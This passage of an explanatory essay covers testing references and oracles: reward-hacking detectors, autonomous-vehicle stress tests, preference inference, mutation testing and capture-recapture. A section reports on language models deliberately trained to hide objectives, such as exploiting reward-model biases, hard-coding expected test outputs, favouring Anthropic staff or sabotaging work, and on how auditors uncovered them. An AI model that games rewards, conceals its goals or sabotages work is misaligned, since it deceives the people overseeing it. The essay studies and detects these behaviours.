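$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 99{,}900} = \frac{90}{2{,}088} \approx 4\%.$$

The nurse has to review about 23 flagged runs for each violation she finds, and she never sees the ten violations that the detector misses. For half of the flagged runs to be violations, the detector could flag only about one harmless run in 1,100.

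Current detectors fall far short of that. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, reports false-positive rates of 2.2 and 3.5 per cent for two of the stronger language models it tested as detectors, and 35 per cent for the weakest. If each caught 90 per cent of the robot's violations, about 3.9, 2.5 and 0.3 per cent of their alarms, respectively, would be real.

When the detector measures surprise, many of the 1,998 false alarms come from harmless runs that are in fact unusual. A wait by the blank wall is rare, so more data on normal behaviour will not make it look ordinary. The search can increase the number of false alarms because it seeks out rare runs. If it raises the share of harmless runs that look unusual from 2 to 20 per cent, there will be 19,980 false alarms, and only 0.4 per cent of all alarms will be real unless the search also produces more violations.

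Computer security has the same difficulty. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), detectors that learn what is normal for each person or device raise far too many alerts when used alone. They become precise when a system weights their signals by rarity and adds them up for each user and across linked accounts.

A second check could help the hospital too. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of the violations it receives and 2 per cent of the harmless runs, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. That leaves 81 violations and about 40 harmless runs, so two alarms in three are real. Another measure of rarity based on the same log would probably make many of the same errors. A check on whether the behaviour is allowed is more likely to make independent errors, but somebody has to specify what is allowed.

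### Collisions that were not the car's fault

Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, runs into this problem even though it has a written definition of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find collisions the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. Any collision is bad, but engineers can't learn what to fix from one like this.

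They added an account of proper driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone followed them. The rules define a safe distance between two road users. For two that are moving in the same direction and react instantly, it is

$$d = \frac{v_1^2}{2b_1} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_2},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_1$ is the speed of the one behind, $b_1$ the braking it must at least manage, $v_2$ the speed of the one in front, and $b_2$ the hardest braking possible for it. The first term is the rear car's stopping distance and the second is the front car's. With the values in the experiment, a car at 40 kilometres an hour needs about 9 metres to a pedestrian who is not moving along the road.

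A similar safe distance applies sideways. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short, and each party must then respond properly, for example by braking hard enough. A party that fails to do so is responsible for any resulting accident.

Corso and colleagues adapted Koren and colleagues' crosswalk simulation, using one pedestrian. The original version of the search counted any collision as a failure. The new version counted a collision only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run, and the penalty for ending without a failure depended on that fraction instead of the miss distance. They trained a search program on each version, drew 1,000 runs from each, and kept those that ended in a collision.

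In the most common collisions found with the original version, the car was not at fault. In one, the car slowed as the pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. In every collision found with the new version, the car behaved improperly at some point, and in most it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight at a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it. Both versions used the same simulator and car, so it was the written account of proper conduct that changed which failures the search found.

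A separate experiment by Corso and colleagues searched for novel failures without such an account. It used two cars and two pedestrians, and rewarded the search for finding failures whose paths differed from those it had already found. It measured this difference as the average distance between corresponding points on the paths.

| Cause of the failure | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
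|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian came too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The cars came too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

The reward for novelty helped by producing ten failures that may point to weaknesses in the driving. But pedestrians still caused most of the failures, and the researchers had to separate the two kinds themselves because the reward did not. They left combining the two rewards for future work.

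RSS supplied a norm that the search could not have derived from the disturbance model or the list of collisions, but people had to choose the values of its parameters. If the car in the example above had a response time of half a second, its safe distance would rise from 9 to about 15 metres, and some conduct that had counted as proper would become improper. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose these values carefully because the values affect which failures the search finds.

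Other norms assign blame differently. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, always counts contact with a vulnerable road user as the car's fault, so the car would be at fault for hitting the pedestrian who walked into its side as it passed. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also includes blame in the search, but assigns it using several models from regulations of a careful and competent driver.

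### Why the porters avoid a noisy floor

Writing such rules takes work, but a program can't learn them just by recording what people do. Suppose nobody ever stops in two of the cells in the porters' log. One is in front of the emergency exit. The other has a loose tile that rattles under a trolley, and the porters dislike the noise. The robot has soft wheels, so nobody would mind if it waited on the loose tile. A reference based on the log would make both waits equally surprising. To tell them apart, the program would have to work out why the porters avoid each cell.

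Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, which is the rule by which the person acts in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. The porters' avoidance of the loose tile, for example, fits all of these explanations:

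| What the porters want | How they act on it | May the robot wait there? |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | They choose sensibly | Yes, if it makes no noise |
| To keep the cell clear | They choose sensibly | No |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed habit | Yes |
| To stop on the loose tile | They always do the opposite of what they want | Yes, and they would be pleased |

A longer log would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

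Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the last two, even though they look absurd. They measure simplicity by algorithmic complexity, so the simplest explanation is the one with the shortest program. A program can calculate the policy from any complete explanation, so no complete explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The "fixed habit" explanation adds only a few symbols to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both what people want and how they act on it also adds only a few symbols to an explanation, so simplicity cannot distinguish people who pursue what they want from people who pursue the opposite.

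Both results assume a reasonable programming language. The researchers also argue, but do not prove, that the explanations people find sensible are more complex than the absurd ones, because the sensible ones must describe human bias in detail.

A good way to test why the porters avoid the loose tile would be to put a carpet over it. If they began to stop there, they had presumably been avoiding the noise. But this conclusion relies on the assumption that porters act more or less sensibly on their preferences. Without that assumption, they might just have a habit of avoiding that cell unless it has a carpet. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they cannot be learned from observation, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough. Scobee and Sastry's method of inferring constraints from routes already relies on the normative assumption that people usually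 choose good routes.

A similar limit applies when an automatic checker grades a language model's answers during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares a checker that is always right with one that gives the same verdicts but sometimes accepts wrong answers. The training record has the same distribution in both cases, so a monitor that uses only this record raises an alarm equally often with or without reward hacking. To tell the cases apart, the monitor needs some information about which answers are correct.

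### What people mean by "normal"

People often agree when they judge each other's aims, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions. This suggests that a person who calls something abnormal may be comparing it with those assumptions rather than with a log of past behaviour.

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe surveyed 92 people on 20 topics, such as how much television people watch. They asked one group for the average amount, another for the ideal amount and a third for a normal amount.

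| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Percentage of middle school students bullied | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% |

The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 topics. Across all 20, the average influenced the normal amount about twice as much as the ideal did.

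In another experiment, people saw pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how good it was. Those then asked to draw a normal stagnar shifted its length from the average towards that of the best one. Those asked to draw an average one did not, so the first group had not simply misremembered the average. Knobe (2022), in *The Average Isn't Normal*, takes such findings as evidence that people usually make sense of the world with a value-laden idea of the normal, and that scientists' frequent use of the plain average is what needs explaining.

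Human judges therefore have an advantage over data, because their sense of what is normal includes some information about what is good. If 34.6 per cent of students cheat on an exam, a case of cheating has a surprise of 1.5 bits when measured against a log of exams. By the same formula, the surprise would be 2.6 bits for a judge who considers 16 per cent normal, and 4.8 bits for someone who used the ideal figure of 3.5 per cent. The judge is still more tolerant than the ideal because cheating is common. For bullying and doctors running late, the normal amount was practically the same as the average, so a judge would do no better than the log.

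Mixing the two ideas also makes the answers harder to interpret. If a nurse says that a wait is "not normal", she may mean that she has never seen it, that it shouldn't happen, or a bit of both. The stagnar experiment suggests that people can separate the average from the normal when the question requires it. Testers should therefore ask her separately whether the robot often does this and whether this is all right. But Bear and Knobe studied amounts and everyday categories, so their results are only indirect evidence about how people would judge a robot.

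### Comparing a policy with a reference policy

A reference can also set a standard of quality instead of frequency. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses one to define reward hacking. Designers usually cannot write down the *true reward*, which is everything they care about, so they train a system on a *proxy* that seems close enough. In one simulation, a program controlled a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true aim was to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy was average speed. The program learned to stop its cars on the on-ramps. This raised the average speed because traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the cars on the ramps did not move.

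The definition uses a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, which here was a standard model of human driving. It has two parts. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under $\pi_0$, which excludes proxies that never made sense. A policy $\pi$ trained on the proxy is then reward hacking if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_0, R),$$

where $J(\pi,R)$ is the average true reward that the policy earns, with earlier rewards counting more. Under this definition, rare behaviour is not wrong in itself. A program that found an unheard-of way to shorten journeys would pass, and the one that blocked the ramps fails.

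Applying this test takes knowledge of the true reward, which designers typically lack. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also prove a guarantee that doesn't require measuring the new policy's true reward. If $\tilde R$ is the proxy, $r$ its correlation with the true reward, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

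where $\chi^2$ measures how far the situations and actions under the new policy differ from those under the reference. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the new policy improves the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to train programs that seek a high proxy reward but pay a penalty for moving away from the reference.

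| True reward (higher is better) | Traffic, in thousands | Blood glucose control, in thousands | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three simulations, but it penalises good and bad departures from the reference policy alike. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained on the true reward did far better than the reference policy, and the best penalised policy closed only about a fifth of that gap. The guarantee does not apply to improvements that require an action the reference policy never takes.

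A poor reference also lowers the threshold. Suppose the hospital's old robot blocked the emergency exit on 30 per cent of its runs and the new one does so on 20 per cent. If they are equally good in every other way, the new robot beats the reference and does not count as reward hacking, even though it still blocks the exit. An excellent reference raises the threshold, so a new robot could fall below it by delivering a few seconds later, which harms nobody.

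*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) replaces the reference policy with two other points of comparison. The first is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system, and only results worse than this count as detrimental. The second is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as the world passing through random states. A result is worse the further it falls from the first value towards the second. If a robot knocks over a vase, the value falls slightly, but if it undoes most of what people have built, the value falls nearly all the way. This gives a scale of harm, but calculating either value requires knowing what people want.

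Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy and the correlation between the two. They note that this correlation doesn't limit the true reward in states the reference policy never visits, so their method assumes the worst about them. That caution is sensible for training, but a tester who did the same would report every new state as a failure.

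### Distance from a trusted policy

Before Laidlaw and colleagues proposed their definition, Pan and colleagues tried to detect reward hacking by comparing policies with a trusted one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), they gave each detector a policy that people had verified as acceptable. The detector then classified other policies as acceptable or problematic based on how much their choices of action differed from the trusted policy's.

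The results depended heavily on the task. The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen problematic policy as more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks. One distance measure scored 88 per cent on a pandemic task but 57 per cent on a traffic task.

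Later detectors for language models still compare against a trusted policy but measure distance differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares compressed internal descriptions of a model's responses with those of responses it gave before reinforcement learning, and treats outliers as signs of reward hacking. In its experiments, responses that exploited the reward were consistently outliers.

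The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that the overall distance between a model's outputs and a reference measures how much the model has changed, but not whether the change is for better or worse. A model can start flattering its users while its outputs, overall, hardly move away from the reference.

The best detector in *RH-Detect* (October 2026) scores 96 per cent on the measure that Pan and colleagues used. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the gap between 89 and 96 per cent does not measure progress. *RH-Detect* also warns that a score pooled over several sources can overstate how well a detector works, because the detector may be separating easy cases of hacking in one source from easy harmless cases in another.

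## How can one check whether a reference contains the constraint?

An engineer can leave a known constraint out of the specification, break it on purpose, and see whether the reference marks the run as a failure. This tests one constraint at a time. Statistical methods can estimate how many constraints a set of references has missed, but they count only those that at least one of the references could have caught.

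### Planting a violation

To test a reference for the hospital robot, an engineer scripts a run in which the robot waits in front of the emergency exit. The engineer then removes every mention of exits from the specification and mixes the scripted run with ordinary ones. If the reference doesn't flag the scripted run, either it doesn't encode the constraint against blocking exits or the search can't extract that constraint from it.

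If the reference marks the run, it may do so only because the run is rare, so the engineer also needs a control, such as an equally unusual wait by the blank wall. A better check is to repeat the test with the plans and records of a hospital whose exit is in another cell, and see whether the alarm moves with the exit. A reference that marks one of the 16 cells at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing one such test, but only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing three in a row with the exit in a different cell each time.

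*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a test of this kind on models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a particular age. The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each. It could only query them for predictions and was not told which had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and all three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

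The reversed risk factors are the closest match to an unwritten constraint, because the instructions did not say which way any factor should work. GPT-6 Astra had to know that drowsiness after a stroke is a bad sign, and it found seven of the eight reversals. A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all eight, but they had given it a list of established risk factors.

GPT-6 Astra reported more problems in clean models than in flawed ones, an average of 17 per audit compared with 10. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check, mostly because they described real but small irregularities. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the test doesn't show what the auditor would have found without that hint.

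The planted flaw also has to be hidden carefully. Before the first audit, Liu and Yang noticed that error messages from their query tool exposed the code that added the flaw, and they fixed this. Otherwise, an auditor could have passed the test without knowing any medicine.

### An oracle that moves with the fault

Planted faults can also expose a reference whose expected results come from the system under test. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found this problem in the tests for an air traffic control simulator. In one earlier defect, a simulated aircraft was instructed to fly a *holding pattern*, a racetrack-shaped path repeated over a fixed point. It flew the right shape 8.5 nautical miles from that point. The tests passed because they checked the order of the legs but not the aircraft's position.

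Canedo responded to such defects with 12 suites of tests that check general properties on thousands of generated flights, then used *mutation testing* to see what they could detect. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as ">" in place of "≥", and runs the tests on every copy. Across four parts of the simulator and 366 mutants, the new suites detected only 3 that the existing hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests detected 64 that the new suites missed.

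One of the new tests required the width of the holding pattern to be within 6 per cent of twice the aircraft's turn radius. A mutant that lowers the holding speed from 230 to 200 knots should fail this test. At a fixed bank angle, the turn radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so the pattern shrinks to $(200/230)^2 \approx 0.76$ of its proper width, which is 24 per cent too narrow. But the test calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function and the aircraft's actual speed of 200 knots instead of the correct 230. The expected width therefore shrank by the same 24 per cent, and the test passed.

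In general, let $m$ be the measured value, $e$ the expected value and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. The test passes if

$$1-\varepsilon \le \frac{m}{e} \le 1+\varepsilon.$$

If a fault multiplies both values by $k$, the ratio stays the same, because $km/ke = m/e$. No flight the program generates can then reveal the fault.

Canedo calls such an oracle *state-anchored*. A *specification-anchored* oracle takes its expectation from values fixed outside the code it judges. The code being judged can influence the verdict by four routes. Canedo closed the routes that were open in the holding-pattern tests, which cover a part of the simulator that has 46 mutants.

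| Route from the code to the verdict | In the holding-pattern tests | Further mutants detected after closing it |
|---|---|---|
| The expected value | The simulator's own function supplied the turn radius | 1 |
| The width of the tolerance | Already closed, because the test fixed it at 6 per cent | – |
| A condition under which the test calculates the expectation | The test used the aircraft's actual speed | 8 |
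| The program that sets up the scenario | It used the simulator's turn-radius function | 0 |

Canedo recovered the 8 mutants without adding a new check, by replacing the actual speed with the speed that published procedure prescribes for the altitude. The number 8 somewhat exaggerates the gain, because the same three tests caught all 8 mutants and most of the mutants caused the same symptom, a wrong holding speed.

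The opposite change made an effective oracle worse. Another part of the simulator keeps a flickering signal steady for up to four seconds, and its tests detected 18 of 19 mutants. When Canedo changed one test to read the elapsed time from the simulator's own timer instead of calculating it independently, the tests detected only 14. A separately written model of the same part detected the same 18 mutants as the original tests, so a second implementation had no advantage over fixed constants.

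Borrowing a value from the code does not always hide faults. Canedo found six instances in the 12 suites, and fixing all six recovered 12 mutants, 11 of them from two instances. In those two, the test used the borrowed value to determine what to compare the measurement with, so the fault cancelled out. The effect also depends on which code is being tested. One test of a terrain warning took the aircraft's vertical speed from the simulator. Fixing it made no difference when the mutants affected only the warning, but recovered three mutants when they also affected the calculation of vertical speed.

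The analysis also showed that no test required two aircraft on a collision course to receive opposite instructions. Canedo wrote such a test, and it failed on the deployed simulator because two aircraft approaching different airports could both be told to climb. The simulator's records had shown opposite instructions in all 147 logged cases because they contained the directions the program first chose, which a later step sometimes changed. Anyone who used those records as a reference would have found nothing wrong.

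All of these measurements come from one system and one author, who wrote the simulator and both sets of tests with the help of language models. The cancellation follows from simple algebra, so it does not depend on who wrote the code, but the study can't show how common the problem is in other systems.

The hospital robot could easily have the same problem. A test might require it to wait in the area its map marks for waiting. If somebody put that area in front of the exit, the robot's behaviour and the test's expected value would both be wrong, and the test would pass. Engineers can look for this problem by checking where each expected value comes from. According to Canedo, this takes minutes per test suite.

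Engineers should also test each oracle on faults that its author didn't choose. Canedo had already tried each oracle on a hand-picked fault but missed the weakness, because the same person wrote the oracle and picked the fault. Generated mutants avoid this bias, but they can only change what the code already does. If the robot's software has no rule about exits, no mutant can delete that rule, so a person has to add the violation to a scenario.

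### Language models with planted secrets

Researchers test auditors of language models by training a model to keep a secret and asking the auditors to find it. The auditors and their tools serve as the reference. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

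*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model acquired this objective. The model's training included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of scoring programs, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. Further training made it act on most of these biases and deny having this objective. In the replicated model, methods that used only its output failed to uncover the objective, but one internal feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias.

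Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the original game with AI agents in place of the human teams. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it 42 per cent of the time. Success depended on searching the training data and examining the internal activity. The model had learned not to reveal the objective in conversation, but the documents it had learned the objective from were still in the data.

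*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later tested more secrets and more tools. It used 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It had ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

| Tool in addition to chat | Secrets found |
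|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model continues answers whose first words a helper model has chosen | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from the auditing tool Petri, with its standard instructions | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

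Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor that could only chat with these models rarely discovered this. When the auditor could also have the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the auditor found the secret in 29 of 32 runs.

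How a model learned its secret mattered as much as the tool. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

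Sometimes the auditor had the right evidence and did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. An interpretability tool showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The features were not usable information for this auditor because it could not extract the secret from them.

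In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues describe a similar loss of evidence. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, though not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Using these and Petri's reports, a researcher who did not know which models were which correctly identified all five within two hours. Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages obscured this evidence because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. This is a reason for testers to look at the highest-scoring runs as well as the averages.

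A test can fail through no fault of the auditor if the plant itself did not work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only 7 showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than an unaltered model.

A successful test can also mislead if the secret was easy to extract. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model talks about its planted bias and how often an auditor without access to its internals finds that bias. *Pando* (2026) found that when models explain their behaviour truthfully, asking them works at least as well as any of the tools that inspect their internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether results on planted behaviours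 carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Estimating how many constraints remain

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. This method is called *capture-recapture*. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), its use for estimating how many faults software inspectors have missed dates back to 1992.

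Suppose two references examine the hospital robot's runs. The first leads the engineers to 20 unwritten constraints and the second to 15, with 10 in common. The second reference therefore found half of the first one's constraints. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 15 constraints are half of the total, so there are 30. In general, if the references find $n_1$ and $n_2$ constraints and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

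$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

The engineers have found $20 + 15 - 10 = 25$ different constraints, so an estimated 5 remain unseen.

This calculation assumes that the references find constraints independently and that all constraints are equally easy to find. Two language models trained on much the same text would probably find many of the same constraints, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. The more similar the references are, the more complete their joint list appears. If they had 14 constraints in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be $300/14 \approx 21.4$. They would have found 21 between them, so it would look as if almost none remained.

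Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture also underestimates the remaining faults with human inspectors, because software development does not fully satisfy the method's assumptions. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Some versions allow the chance of detection to vary, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts these by whether it varies between bugs, between testers or both.

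Engineers can estimate how many constraints a reference misses by planting violations. Suppose they plant violations of 20 constraints, and the reference detects 16 of them, along with natural violations of 12 other constraints. If it detects 80 per cent of the natural ones too, there are about 15 in total, and it has missed about 3. This assumes that natural violations are as easy to detect as planted ones, so engineers who plant only glaring violations will underestimate how many constraints the reference misses.

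### The chance that the next run shows something new

A tester may also want to know whether it is worth running the search any longer. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapted another method from ecology to answer this for *fuzzing*, which means testing a program automatically with huge numbers of generated inputs. Each kind of behaviour counts as a species, and each input as an animal that somebody has caught. If $f_1$ species have turned up exactly once in $n$ inputs, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input reveals a new species is

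$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is because, if we set aside one of the $n$ inputs at random, its species is missing from the rest only if that input was its sole example, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ inputs. For example, if 1,000 runs of the hospital robot include 12 kinds of behaviour that occurred only once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 1.2 per cent. That chance could come from one undiscovered kind or from dozens of much rarer ones, and the estimate doesn't measure how serious they are.

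The reasoning assumes that the runs are a random sample, but a good search steers towards new behaviour. Böhme tested the estimate for a total of more than eight months on six programs, using a popular fuzzer that steers in this way. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) cautions that the remaining risk applies only to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. Researchers are still examining how reliable such methods are, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to assess estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

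### Constraints that neither method counts

Suppose there are 30 constraints that either reference could catch. The first catches each with probability two-thirds and the second with probability one-half, independently. On average, they catch 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and the estimate of 30 is correct. If we add 100 constraints that neither reference encodes, these counts don't change, so the estimate is still 30 although the total is now 130.

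The Good-Turing estimate has the same limit, because something has to sort the runs into species. Böhme therefore offers a guarantee only about *detectable* vulnerabilities, those that the program analysing each input can identify. Suppose the hospital's analysis distinguishes only collisions, late deliveries and normal runs, and the robot blocks the exit in 300 of 1,000 runs. If those 300 runs involve no collisions or late deliveries, they all count as normal. If each of the three kinds has occurred more than once, $f_1$ is zero, and so is the estimated chance of finding anything new. Sorting the runs by waiting place would not help, because the cell in front of the exit would be one of 16 familiar places.

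A very different reference can reveal a gap that the first two share. Suppose a nurse watches some runs and names 10 constraints, only 4 of which are among the engineers' 25. Treating the 25 as the first catch and her 10 as the second gives an estimated total of $25 \times 10 / 4 \approx 63$, more than twice the earlier figure. But the estimate still leaves out constraints that she would not recognise either, such as a rule that only the night staff know.
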